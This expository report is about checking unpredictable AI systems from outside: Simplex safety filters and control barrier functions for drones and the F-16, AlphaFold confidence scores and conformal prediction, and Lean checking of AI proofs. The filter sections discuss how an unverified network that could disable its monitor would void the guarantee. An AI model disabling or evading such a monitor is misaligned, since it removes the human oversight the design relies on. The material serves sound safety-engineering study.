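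Races with several autonomous drones confirmed part of this list. MonoRace could not detect other drones, and in 2025 it flew into one while lapping slower competitors. In a four-drone race in January 2026, two drones clipped gates almost immediately and a third spiraled off course. The teams could usefully predict that other drones would cause trouble, but not at which gate, and knowing about a danger did not limit how often it would cause a crash.

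### The Simplex design

A safety filter can set such a limit without anyone understanding the controller. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which was already 20 years old when *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) recommended it for controllers that use machine learning. It has four parts:

- The primary controller does the job well, but nobody has verified it. It can be a neural network or a human pilot.
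- The monitor predicts whether the primary controller's next command would lead to danger.
- The backup controller is simple and does only one thing, such as braking or pulling up.
- The switch decides which controller's command reaches the vehicle.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, distinguish between allowed states and safe states. A car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour is in an allowed state because it has not hit anything, but the state is unsafe because the car can no longer stop in time. The safe set S contains only the states from which the backup controller can keep the system in allowed states forever.

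Let x be the current state of the vehicle, such as its position and speed, and let F(x, u) be the state that follows if the vehicle carries out command u. The switching rule is

u_actual = u_primary, if F(x, u_primary) is in S

u_actual = u_backup, otherwise

If the vehicle starts in S, it stays there. When the rule accepts the primary controller's command, the monitor has just checked that the next state is in S. When the rule rejects the command, the backup controller keeps the vehicle in S, by the definition of S. The same reasoning applies to every later step.

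This argument does not depend on how the primary controller chooses its commands. The vehicle would stay in S whether the controller was a superhuman network or a random number generator. Engineers can therefore retrain or replace the controller without repeating the proof, and the proof does not get harder as the controller becomes more complex. Vinge's principle may mean that nobody can predict the commands, but the filter only has to compute the consequences of each one after the controller proposes it.

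Describing S with a formula is often impractical for complicated vehicles. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the monitor can instead simulate the backup maneuver from the predicted next state. It accepts the command if the simulated vehicle breaks no limit and ends in a state known to be safe, such as a standstill. Even the backup controller can then be an unverified program, because whenever it fails to find a new safe path, the vehicle follows the last path that passed the check.

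### A vehicle approaching a wall

Suppose a vehicle drives toward a wall at speed v and can brake at a rate b. Its stopping distance is

v² / (2b)

A vehicle moving at 20 m/s, with brakes that slow it by 5 m/s every second, needs 400 / 10 = 40 m to stop. The filter must start braking before the distance to the wall falls below 40 m. Until then, the primary controller can issue any command that does not take the vehicle past that point.

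This calculation assumes that the filter's speed measurement is exact and that the brakes respond at once. A delay of t seconds at constant speed v adds vt to the distance. A small percentage error in the measured speed causes about twice that percentage error in the calculated stopping distance, because the distance depends on the square of the speed.

| Conditions at a measured speed of 20 m/s | Distance needed |
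|---|---:|
| Everything exact | 40 m |
| True speed is 22 m/s | 48.4 m |
| Brakes achieve only 4 m/s² | 50 m |
| Half a second's delay at constant speed | 50 m |
| Half a second's delay while accelerating at 3 m/s² | 56.6 m |
| True speed 22 m/s, brakes at 4 m/s², half a second's delay at constant speed | 71.5 m |

A true speed 10 percent above the reading therefore adds 21 percent to the braking distance. If the filter did not account for this error and started braking 40 m from the wall, the vehicle would hit the wall at about 9 m/s. The fifth row covers a primary controller that keeps accelerating the vehicle until the brakes take hold. A filter has to allow for this case if its design assumes nothing about how that controller behaves.

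To keep its guarantee, a filter has to allow for the worst combination of conditions it is designed to handle, which makes the vehicle slower. Suppose the vehicle's sensors reach only 40 m ahead. With exact knowledge it could travel at 20 m/s. If the true speed could be 10 percent above the reading, the brakes could be as weak as 4 m/s², and the response could take half a second, it would have to keep its measured speed below about 14.5 m/s. On most days the brakes would be better than that, so the vehicle would give up more than a quarter of its speed unnecessarily.

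### Control barrier functions

A Simplex filter does nothing until the last safe moment and then brakes as hard as it can. A control barrier function allows it to intervene gradually. The function h(x) measures how much safety margin is left. It is positive inside the safe set, zero at the edge and negative outside. The filter accepts only commands for which

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive number that the engineers choose. In plain terms, the margin may shrink, but more and more slowly as it runs out. With α = 0.5 per second, a margin of 10 m may shrink by at most 5 m per second, and a margin of zero may not shrink at all. A margin that starts positive and obeys this rule can approach zero but never becomes negative.

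For many vehicles, the equation of motion has the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where f describes what the vehicle does on its own and g describes the effect of the command. The condition then becomes

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x)

where ∇h describes how h changes with each part of the state. At any given moment the only unknown is u. The filter chooses the u that satisfies the condition and is closest to what the primary controller asked for, so an acceptable command passes through unchanged.

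For the vehicle and the wall, the margin is the distance d minus the stopping distance:

h = d − v² / (2b)

If u is the vehicle's acceleration, then d shrinks at rate v and v changes at rate u, which gives

dh/dt = −v(1 + u/b)

Substituting this into the condition sets an upper limit on the acceleration:

u ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

With b = 5 and α = 0.5, a vehicle traveling at 20 m/s would have these limits:

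| Distance to wall | Margin h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 120 m | 80 m | 5 m/s² |
| 80 m | 40 m | 0 |
| 60 m | 20 m | −2.5 m/s² (half braking) |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

The vehicle always has an acceptable command, because full braking makes dh/dt zero. But the gentler intervention starts earlier, so at 80 m the vehicle is no longer allowed to speed up, although it needs only 40 m to stop. A larger α would delay the intervention and make it more abrupt.

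Engineers disagree about which kind of filter works more smoothly. Hobbs and colleagues associate chattering, or rapid switching back and forth, with Simplex, and say that barrier functions avoid it but require more computation. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chattering as a drawback of safety filters and prefers Simplex for vehicles with little computing power. To prevent chattering, Simplex designs often keep the backup controller in charge until the danger has clearly passed.

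### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The US Air Force has flown a filter of this kind since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) protects F-16 pilots who lose consciousness or do not notice that they are about to hit the ground. The primary controller is a human, and the backup is a single maneuver in which the aircraft rolls its wings level and then pulls up at 5 g. The system continually predicts the path this maneuver would take and compares it with a map of the terrain. If the predicted path comes within a safety buffer of the terrain, the system starts the maneuver.

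In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. As Hobbs and colleagues recount, the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, shouted three times for the student to recover. Auto GCAS took over at about the third call and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

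Hobbs and colleagues put the reliability of Auto GCAS at 98 percent. This is far from the standard for commercial aircraft, where engineers must show that a catastrophic failure would happen less than once in a billion flight hours. But Auto GCAS matters only after the pilot has failed. If the 98 percent means that it prevents 49 out of 50 crashes that would otherwise happen, it makes those crashes fifty times rarer without making the pilot any more predictable.

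The designers could have made the system more cautious, but pilots would not have accepted it. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off. In a 1995 study, pilots dived toward the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The researchers concluded from these choices that an automatic recovery would not annoy pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. At 400 knots, an aircraft covers about 300 meters in that time.

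Preventing collisions ranked third in the requirements for Auto GCAS, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system does not intervene during landing or aerial refueling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when a component it depends on has failed. The pilot can also interrupt a maneuver or turn the system off. These exceptions are sensible, but they mean that Auto GCAS does not always bound the aircraft's behavior, whereas an ideal Simplex filter would.

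The off switch helped human pilots trust the system. Letting an unverified network turn off the filter would invalidate the Simplex argument, which requires every command to pass through the filter.

The F-16's record is good evidence that a filter can work on a fast aircraft, but pilots rarely fly straight at the ground. A network trained to minimize lap times would be rewarded for flying at the edge of the safe set all the time. If the filter's model were slightly wrong there, the error would affect the network far more often than it would a human pilot.

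### What a filter needs

Every guarantee in this section depends on a model of how the vehicle moves. Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees derived from a model no longer hold if the real vehicle departs significantly from it. Engineers can allow for limited errors by predicting a range of possible paths and requiring all of them to be safe, but a wider range leaves the primary controller less freedom to maneuver.

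The filter also needs accurate sensors. When MonoRace's accelerometer exceeded its limit, the drone's estimate of its position was wrong. A filter using the same estimate would have approved the commands that led to the crash. It would have needed an independent measurement, or a way to detect that the estimate had become unreliable and widen its margins in time.

A safety filter must also model other vehicles. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a filter for autonomous vehicles that predicts every position the vehicle could reach and every position an opponent could reach. If the two regions overlap, a backup controller takes over. This addresses collisions between opponents, which caused four of Swift's ten defeats, but two racing drones flying close together would almost always have overlapping regions. A filter strict enough to rule out collisions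 might therefore prevent overtaking altogether.

Finally, the vehicle needs a safe fallback. A car can stop and a multirotor drone can hover, but an airplane has to keep moving, so its fallback may be to circle in empty airspace. For a spacecraft, it may be a safe orbit. A fallback is harder to find when the vehicle must respect several limits. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace. If a separate filter enforces each limit, the aircraft may avoid the ground first and cross the airspace boundary as a result. A combined filter could look for a maneuver that satisfies both limits, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

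## Confidence scores in protein structure prediction

A protein structure predictor returns a file of coordinates, along with estimates of how far off they may be. If those estimates are accurate, users can decide how much to rely on the prediction before acting on it. A racing drone, by contrast, acts on its network's output immediately, which is why engineers put a filter between the network and the drone.

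A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that folds into a shape. This shape largely determines what the protein does. To measure it, researchers often grow crystals of the protein, fire X-rays at them, calculate a map of where the electrons are, and fit a model of the atoms to the map. This takes months or years of work for a single protein, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021). At that time, researchers had measured the shapes of about 100,000 distinct proteins but knew the amino acid sequences of billions.

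### From a sequence to coordinates

AlphaFold, which DeepMind built, predicts the shape from the sequence. The second version, AlphaFold 2, works as follows:

1. A search program finds related sequences from other organisms and lines them up with the original.
2. A neural network processes this alignment together with a table that has an entry for every pair of residues. If two positions tend to change together across related proteins, those residues are probably close to each other in the folded shape.
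3. A second part of the network turns the table into a position and orientation for each residue, and then places the atoms.
4. The network takes its own result as a new input and refines it a few times.

Jumper and colleagues trained the network on measured structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. They then used it to predict about 350,000 more structures, kept the most confident predictions, and trained the same design again from scratch on the measured structures and the predictions they had kept.

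The usual measure of accuracy is the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD). A program lays the predicted structure over the measured one as closely as possible and finds the distance d between the two positions of one particular carbon atom in each of the N residues. Then

RMSD = √((d₁² + d₂² + … + d_N²) / N)

CASP is a blind test held every two years, in which research groups predict protein structures that laboratories have not yet made public. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median error of 0.96 ångströms (Å), measured as RMSD over the best-fitting 95 percent of residues. The next best method had a median error of 2.8 Å. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide.

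### Superhuman compared with what?

Nobody can read a list of several hundred amino acids and write down where the atoms will go, so there is no human performance to compare AlphaFold with. Its predictions can only be judged against laboratory measurement, which is slower but more accurate. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) compared AlphaFold's predictions with 215 recently measured structures. The median RMSD was 1.0 Å, whereas two measurements of the same protein in different crystals typically differ by 0.6 Å.

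Some researchers had argued that when a prediction disagrees with a measured model, the measured model may be wrong, because X-ray data are unclear in places. Terwilliger and colleagues tested this on 102 proteins by comparing both with electron density maps. The average correlation with the maps was 0.86 for the measured models and 0.56 for the predictions. The team had calculated the maps with help from AlphaFold's predictions and without the measured models, so any bias should have favored AlphaFold.

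AlphaFold is therefore superhuman at inferring a protein's structure from its sequence, but not at determining structures when experiments are allowed. This also makes it partly predictable, because someone who has already measured a protein's structure in the laboratory can use that measurement to predict AlphaFold's output, usually to within an ångström or two.

### Predictors in 2026

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. On one set of small molecules bound to proteins, it placed about 81 percent within 2 Å of their true position, compared with 38 percent for the best earlier method. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) cites these figures, but its own experiments were less favorable to the model.

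The basic problem of predicting a single compact protein's structure is close to solved. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that in 2024 the entrants did not miss the overall fold of any target. But CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques for Protein Structure Prediction* (2026) says the 2024 results suggest a plateau, and lists antibodies bound to their antigens as a major area of failure.

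Developers have since reported progress on these harder cases. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of DeepMind, said that its IsoDDE system more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the protein–drug combinations least like the training data. Biohub (2026), a research organization, released ESMFold2 in May and reported that it predicts antibody binding better than AlphaFold 3. A team from Nankai University and a supercomputing center in Tianjin came first in several categories of the latest CASP, including single proteins and immune complexes, according to the news report *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (毛 and 杨, 2026). The results appeared at the end of November. The team's system runs several predictors and chooses among their results. A ranking only compares entrants, so it does not show how accurate the winner was.

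### Two estimates of error

AlphaFold's first confidence score, pLDDT, is a prediction of another score called lDDT, which measures how well a predicted structure reproduces distances between nearby residues. To score one residue, a program lists its distances to neighbors within 15 Å in the measured structure. It then calculates the share of these distances that the prediction matches to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å, and averages the four shares. If a residue has 20 neighbors and the prediction matches 10, 14, 18 and 20 of the distances at the four tolerances, the shares are 50, 70, 90 and 100 percent and the score is 77.5.

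During training the measured structure is available, so the program can calculate the true lDDT of each prediction. A small second network learns to estimate this score from the main network's internal numbers. Training penalizes estimates that are too high or too low, so always reporting high confidence brings no advantage. For a new protein with no measured structure, the small network's estimate is the pLDDT. EMBL-EBI's *pLDDT* explains that the score runs from 0 to 100, with a separate value for each residue. Researchers usually treat values above 90 as very high confidence and values below 70 as low.

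The second score, predicted aligned error, concerns how distant parts of the protein are arranged relative to each other. For every pair of residues i and j, it gives the expected error, in ångströms, in the position of residue j if the predicted and true structures were aligned at residue i. The network learns to predict this error the same way it learns the first score, from cases where the true error is known.

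Suppose a protein has two rigid parts joined by a flexible link. The expected error might be 2 Å for pairs of residues within either part and 20 Å for pairs that span both. A user could then rely on the shape of each part but not on their relative position. The pLDDT could still be above 90 throughout both parts, because it depends only on distances to neighboring residues.

Terwilliger and colleagues examined a region of a protein (Protein Data Bank code 7naz) where every residue had a pLDDT above 90. The prediction closely matches the electron density map near residue 156 but is shifted to one side near residue 235. Small errors can accumulate along the chain and bend the whole structure, even when each stretch is almost right. The predicted aligned error between residues 156 and 235 is therefore a better guide to whether the distance between them is reliable than their two high pLDDT scores.

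### How well confidence matches measured error

Jumper and colleagues compared pLDDT with true lDDT for 10,795 protein chains that were newer than the training data. The best-fitting line was

lDDT = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17

Chains with a pLDDT of 90 had a true score of about 88.6 on average, so pLDDT had almost no overall bias. The correlation was 0.76, and individual chains often scored well above or below the average for their pLDDT.

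Terwilliger and colleagues measured the errors in ångströms. The last row of the table compares two measurements of the same protein in different crystals.

| pLDDT of the residue | Median error | Error above 2 Å |
|---|---:|---:|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80–90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70–80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Two measurements | 0.3 Å | 5% |

AlphaFold's confidence scores rank residues well by accuracy, since large errors are almost eight times as common in the lowest band as in the highest. But one in ten positions predicted with the highest confidence is still off by more than 2 Å, enough to mislead someone fitting a drug into a pocket. Variation between measurements accounts for part of this, since one in twenty positions differs by that much when the same protein is measured twice.

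Most of the errors are small, but a few are so large that the prediction is wrong. In a coral protein (PDB code 7s5L), AlphaFold gave a short stretch of the chain a pLDDT above 90, yet its prediction there hardly matched the electron density map. The experimental model fit the same map very closely.

Terwilliger and colleagues checked predicted side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the main chain, against both the measured models and the X-ray data. Among residues with a pLDDT of at least 70, 20 percent of side chains pointed a different way from the measured model, and 7 percent were clearly incompatible with the X-ray data. The share of incompatible side chains was also 7 percent among the residues that experimenters had singled out in their publications, often because those residues matter to the protein's function.

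The test proteins were easier than most. AlphaFold gave 86 percent of their residues a pLDDT above 90, compared with 36 percent of the residues in human proteins. Users who judge AlphaFold by its average accuracy on the test proteins will therefore expect too much, unless they allow for the pLDDT scores.

*CalPro*, a paper proposing a way to correct such scores, says they are not calibrated. This is compatible with the nearly perfect line that Jumper and colleagues found. A pLDDT of 90 is a prediction of a distance score, not a 90 percent chance of being right, and such predictions can be accurate on average but too high for a particular kind of protein.

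The scores are also a poor guide for choosing between similar predictions. AlphaFold users commonly generate five candidate structures and keep the one with the highest confidence. Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, tested this method on 100 proteins unlike any in the training data. The highest-confidence candidate was the most accurate about 25 percent of the time for AlphaFold 3 and at most 35 percent for AlphaFold 2, compared with 20 percent for a random choice. The five candidates are usually almost the same, so a wrong choice lowered the TM-score, a measure of overall similarity that runs from 0 to 1, by an average of only 0.01 to 0.02, although the largest loss was 0.17.

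General-purpose models don't come with a trained confidence score like this. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) had 12 coding agents predict protein structures without specialized networks. The best agent scored 56.9 out of 100 with access to databases of known sequences and structures, and 24.1 without. Feedback from physics-based energy calculations was barely better than guessing at identifying the better of two attempts by the same agent.

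### Proteins without a single fixed shape

Some stretches of protein have no stable shape. AlphaFold still returns coordinates for these disordered regions, usually with low confidence. About 42 percent of the residues in human proteins have a pLDDT below 70, and disorder probably accounts for many of them. A low score can therefore mean either that AlphaFold failed to predict the structure or that the region has no stable structure, and users cannot tell which from the score alone.

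High scores can also be wrong for unnatural sequences. The review *AlphaFold3* describes tests on artificial proteins made of one short sequence repeated exactly. AlphaFold 2 often predicted an unrealistic, neat coil with high confidence. AlphaFold 3 predicted these coils less often and gave them lower scores.

Fold-switching proteins are harder still, since they take on two stable shapes depending on conditions. Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024) tested 92 of them in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*. Both shapes of each protein had been measured, and most were probably in the training data. The researchers generated more than 280,000 predictions with several versions of AlphaFold and several ways of varying its input, but obtained both shapes for only 32 of the 92 proteins. They succeeded with one of seven other fold switchers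 that were not in the training data.

With the most successful way of varying the input, about 30 percent of all predictions matched neither of a protein's two measured shapes, compared with nearly 70 percent of the most confident predictions. Keeping only the most confident predictions would therefore have discarded many correct structures and left mostly wrong ones. When AlphaFold 2 was more confident in one of the two real shapes, that shape was the more stable one only half the time, which is no better than chance.

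Chakravarty and colleagues chose these proteins because they are unusual, so the figures do not apply to proteins in general. But according to *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, newer models, including AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2, still tend to produce a single dominant shape. The confidence scores estimate how close a prediction is to a single correct structure, and the models learned to make these estimates from an archive in which most proteins have only one structure.

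### Damaged proteins

Feldman and colleagues tested how damaging a protein's sequence affects AlphaFold 3's prediction of its structure. In 200 proteins, they replaced 5, 10, 20, 40 or 70 percent of the residues, choosing substitutions likely to do the most damage, such as a large water-attracting residue in place of a small water-repelling one. They compared the prediction for each damaged sequence with the prediction for the original, and counted a TM-score of at least 0.5 as the same overall fold.

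Single-chain proteins kept the same predicted fold on average even with 40 percent of their residues replaced. AlphaFold 3's overall confidence score fell slowly, averaging 0.73 with 5 percent replaced and 0.62 with 20 percent. Users commonly treat scores above 0.6 as high confidence.

Nobody made these damaged proteins in a laboratory, so a few might keep their shape, but that is a poor explanation for the pattern across 200 proteins. ESMFold is an older predictor that does not use an alignment of related sequences. Its predictions changed much sooner, but the new ones may not have been right.

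Feldman and colleagues also found that AlphaFold 3's confidence in its predictions for single-chain proteins was higher when the protein was more similar to its closest match in the training data (a correlation of 0.39). They take this as a sign that the scores partly reflect familiarity. They may be right, but the correlation is weak evidence of a fault, because predictions for familiar shapes are probably more accurate, which would justify higher scores.

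Masters and colleagues ran a more direct test, in which the right answer follows from physics. They started with CDK2, a human protein whose pocket holds the molecule ATP. ATP is strongly negatively charged, and positively charged residues in the pocket help hold it in place. They replaced the 11 residues that touch ATP and used four predictors, including AlphaFold 3, to predict where ATP would now go. They also used physical simulations of the altered proteins to estimate how often ATP would stay in the pocket.

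| Change to the pocket | Intended effect | Simulated chance that ATP is bound |
|---|---|---:|
| None | – | 61% |
| All 11 residues become glycine, the smallest | Removes the side chains that hold ATP | 42% |
| All 11 become phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water | Fills the pocket | 0% |
| Each becomes a residue with very different properties | Changes the pocket's shape and chemistry | 0% |

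The predictors mostly kept ATP in or near its original position, sometimes with atoms overlapping. For the glycine change this is not clearly wrong, because the simulation also left ATP bound much of the time, but that reasoning does not apply to the other two changes. CDK2 with ATP was in the training data, but three of the four predictors behaved the same way on a second protein that was not in the training data.

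The researchers then applied the three changes to 285 protein–molecule pairs and tested AlphaFold 3 on all of them. Among pairs with a confidence score above 80, it placed the molecule within 2 Å of the original position 78 percent of the time when the protein was intact. After the changes, it still did so 42 to 52 percent of the time, depending on the change.

Masters and colleagues suggest this happens because the search for related sequences probably finds the same relatives even after someone alters 11 residues, so most of the network's input stays the same. Knowing this, a person can predict a class of failures from the system's design, without the kind of automated search that exposed KataGo's weaknesses. The prediction is still incomplete, because none of the features the researchers examined, including protein family and the number of similar training examples, showed which pairs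 were vulnerable.

### Turning scores into guarantees

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns any confidence score, even a poor one, into a bound on how often errors will exceed a stated size. It needs calibration cases, where both the prediction and the true answer are known.

Suppose a researcher picks one random residue from each of nine measured proteins. For each residue, she divides the actual error by the typical error for its pLDDT band, using the medians in the earlier table. In order of size, the nine ratios are

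0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.4, 1.8, 2.5, 6.0

She wants a range that will contain the error for a tenth protein at least 80 percent of the time. With n calibration cases and a tolerated failure rate α, she takes the ratio at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth ratio is 2.5. If the new residue has a pLDDT above 90, its error should be at most 2.5 × 0.6 = 1.5 Å. If its pLDDT is between 70 and 80, the error should be at most 2.5 × 1.5 = 3.75 Å.

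The guarantee follows from counting. If the tenth protein comes from the same source as the other nine, its ratio is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among them. It exceeds 2.5 only if it ranks ninth or tenth, which happens with 20 percent probability. This reasoning uses no facts about proteins or neural networks, so it works even for a system that nobody understands. A worse confidence score makes the ranges wider, but the guarantee still holds.

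Guaranteeing a low failure rate takes a lot of data. With n calibration proteins, the lowest rate the researcher can guarantee is 1 in n + 1, so nine proteins allow a guarantee of 1 in 10. A guarantee of one in a million would take 999,999 proteins, about ten times the number whose structures people had measured by 2021.

The guarantee is also an average over all cases. If nine-tenths of proteins are ordinary and their errors stay within the range 95 percent of the time, the method can meet a 90 percent guarantee even though errors for the remaining tenth, which could be the fold switchers, stay within it only 45 percent of the time.

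The most fragile assumption is that new cases resemble the calibration cases. The Protein Data Bank contains proteins that laboratories managed to measure, most of them natural and stable. A newly designed protein or one with a rebuilt binding site comes from a different source, so the counting argument fails. *CalPro* measured a milder shift, between types of experiment. With standard methods, the share of cases inside the predicted range fell by 15 to 25 percent. With the paper's own method, which also uses prior knowledge such as which regions are disordered, it fell by 5 percent or less.

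Researchers already use conformal prediction for a related task, searching databases for proteins with a particular function. *Functional protein mining with conformal guarantees* (2025) describes a method that lets the user choose an acceptable error rate and turns raw similarity scores into calibrated probabilities. The user can then decide how many false leads are worth the cost of testing.

### Predicting without acting

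A wrong structure can do harm only if someone uses it, and many uses include a test. *AlphaFold two years on* explains that crystallographers use predictions as starting models when they interpret X-ray data. Their software converts pLDDT into an estimate of the uncertainty in each atom's position, so doubtful regions count for less. If a prediction is wrong, the X-ray data can expose the error.

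Protein design works similarly. Biohub's researchers used ESMFold2 to design proteins that attach to five targets involved in cancer and immunity, then made them in the laboratory. Depending on the target, 36 to 88 percent of the compact designs bound, as did 15 to 29 percent of those based on antibodies. A system that failed this often would be useless for flying an aircraft, but a failed protein design wastes only some laboratory work, and the experiment shows which designs to keep.

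AlphaFold's safety depends heavily on how people use it. Its confidence scores help researchers decide which predictions to test, but the scores are not accurate enough to replace the tests. Tests cover only a tiny fraction of predictions. Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* offers more than 260 million, and Biohub has published 1.1 billion.

Other programs also use predictions before any person sees them. Some design tools repeatedly alter a sequence and use a structure predictor to find which changes help. Feldman and colleagues point out that if the predicted structure barely responds to a change, the prediction gives the design tool no useful guidance. A laboratory test can still reject a bad design, but that protection would disappear, with no change to the network, if someone connected the same predictor to equipment that made and used its designs automatically.

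Testing also protects only against inaccurate predictions. If someone wants to design a harmful protein, an accurate prediction is more dangerous than an inaccurate one, and a successful laboratory test increases the danger.

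## Proof checkers and AI mathematics

A computer program can check a mathematical proof that someone has written in a precise enough language, whereas checking a predicted protein structure takes laboratory work. General-purpose models now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Nobody could have predicted these proofs line by line without already having them, but a checker can still rule out errors of logic in them.

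### What the models proved in 2026

In May, an OpenAI model settled the unit distance problem, a question from 1946 about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture*, it was a general-purpose reasoning model, not trained specifically for mathematics.

On October 6, OpenAI released hundreds of papers by a newer internal model. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372. OpenAI counted 63 percent of these as full solutions. No mathematician has solved open problems at anything like that rate, so the model is superhuman by this measure.

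Its success rate would have been hard to forecast. It produced results on 372 of 4,000 problems, or about 9 percent, whereas OpenAI had reported 45 percent in an earlier announcement. Such rates depend heavily on which problems people choose.

Later that month, OpenAI obtained a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. A wave can focus very sharply, but under the conjecture it does so only briefly and is much more spread out at a typical moment. OpenAI had the proof on October 18 and finished a version in Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check, the next day, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026). Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. The new proof covers every dimension and relies on a newly constructed differential equation.

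OpenAI's model settled how fast anyone can multiply matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The schoolbook method for two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ multiplications. Mathematicians had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.371 by 2024, and many expected it to reach 2 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). In October, OpenAI released a method with exponent 9/4, or 2.25, and on November 24 it released a proof that no method can have a lower exponent. For n = 1,000, ignoring constant factors, the schoolbook method takes a billion steps and the new one takes about 5.6 million. The constant factors matter in practice, so Maier does not expect computers to multiply matrices any faster.

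The proof that 9/4 is the limit works by contradiction. If a faster method existed, it could be used to repeatedly shrink a kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different, until the network was smaller than a separate theorem allows.

### Finding and checking

Suppose someone wants to split 8051 into two smaller factors. Dividing by each prime in turn fails 22 times before 83 works. A cleverer person might notice that 8051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). Checking the answer takes the same single multiplication, 83 × 97 = 8051, whether the factors came from trial division, the shortcut, or a lucky guess.

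A more impressive example is the Jacobian conjecture, which is about polynomial maps. Such a map takes several numbers and returns equally many, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example,

F(x, y) = (x + y², y)

has an inverse, (x, y) → (x − y², y), which recovers the original numbers. The Jacobian of a map is a formula, built from its derivatives, for how much the map stretches space near each point. For F it is 1 everywhere. The conjecture, as Tao (2026) states it in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, was that a polynomial map always has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian is the same nonzero number everywhere.

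In July 2026 a counterexample that people had found with Anthropic's model Fable showed that this is false in three or more dimensions. Checking a counterexample takes two steps:

1. Calculate the Jacobian and confirm that every term containing a variable cancels.
2. Put two different points into the map and confirm that they give the same result. No inverse could tell which of the two points to return.

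Tao noted that the check is extremely quick, but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find the map.

Only 78 of the 372 October results were counterexamples. A theorem about infinitely many cases is harder to check than a counterexample, because no one can calculate every case. Someone has to follow the argument, and a single bad step can invalidate it.

### How Lean checks a proof

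A formal proof spells out every step, down to the basic rules of logic, so that a program can check it. Mathematicians who write formal proofs mostly use Lean. Lean's shared library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can cite (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

This short Lean theorem states that 8051 is not prime:

```
theorem composite :
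    ∃ a b : Nat, a > 1 ∧ b > 1 ∧ a * b = 8051 :=
  ⟨83, 97, by decide⟩
```

Everything between the name and the symbol := is the formal statement. It reads "there are natural numbers a and b, both greater than 1, whose product is 8051". The last line is the proof. Lean processes it as follows:

1. It substitutes 83 for a and 97 for b, which leaves three facts to prove: 83 > 1, 97 > 1 and 83 × 97 = 8051.
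2. The command "by decide" makes Lean generate a detailed proof of these facts.
3. A relatively small program called the kernel goes through the complete proof. It confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by an allowed rule, and that the last step gives the formal statement.

If the proof contained 96 in place of 97, the product would be 7968 and Lean would reject the proof. A mistake in step 2 would also be harmless, because the kernel would reject the faulty proof. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, calls the software that prepares proofs for the kernel "untrusted by design" in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026).

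People used to write formal proofs by hand. For the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, this took roughly 20 years of human work. AI models can now translate a written proof into Lean. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 11 days. The model that produced the results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* also formalized its own arguments. Mathematicians with an ordinary AI subscription can have a model formalize their papers, and *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) links to instructions.

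### What an accepted proof guarantees

If the kernel works correctly and Lean's basic axioms are consistent, a proof that the kernel accepts establishes its formal statement. As with the commands that a safety filter checks, it doesn't matter whether a mathematician, a language model or a random symbol generator produced the proof. However many wrong proofs the model produces, the kernel will reject them.

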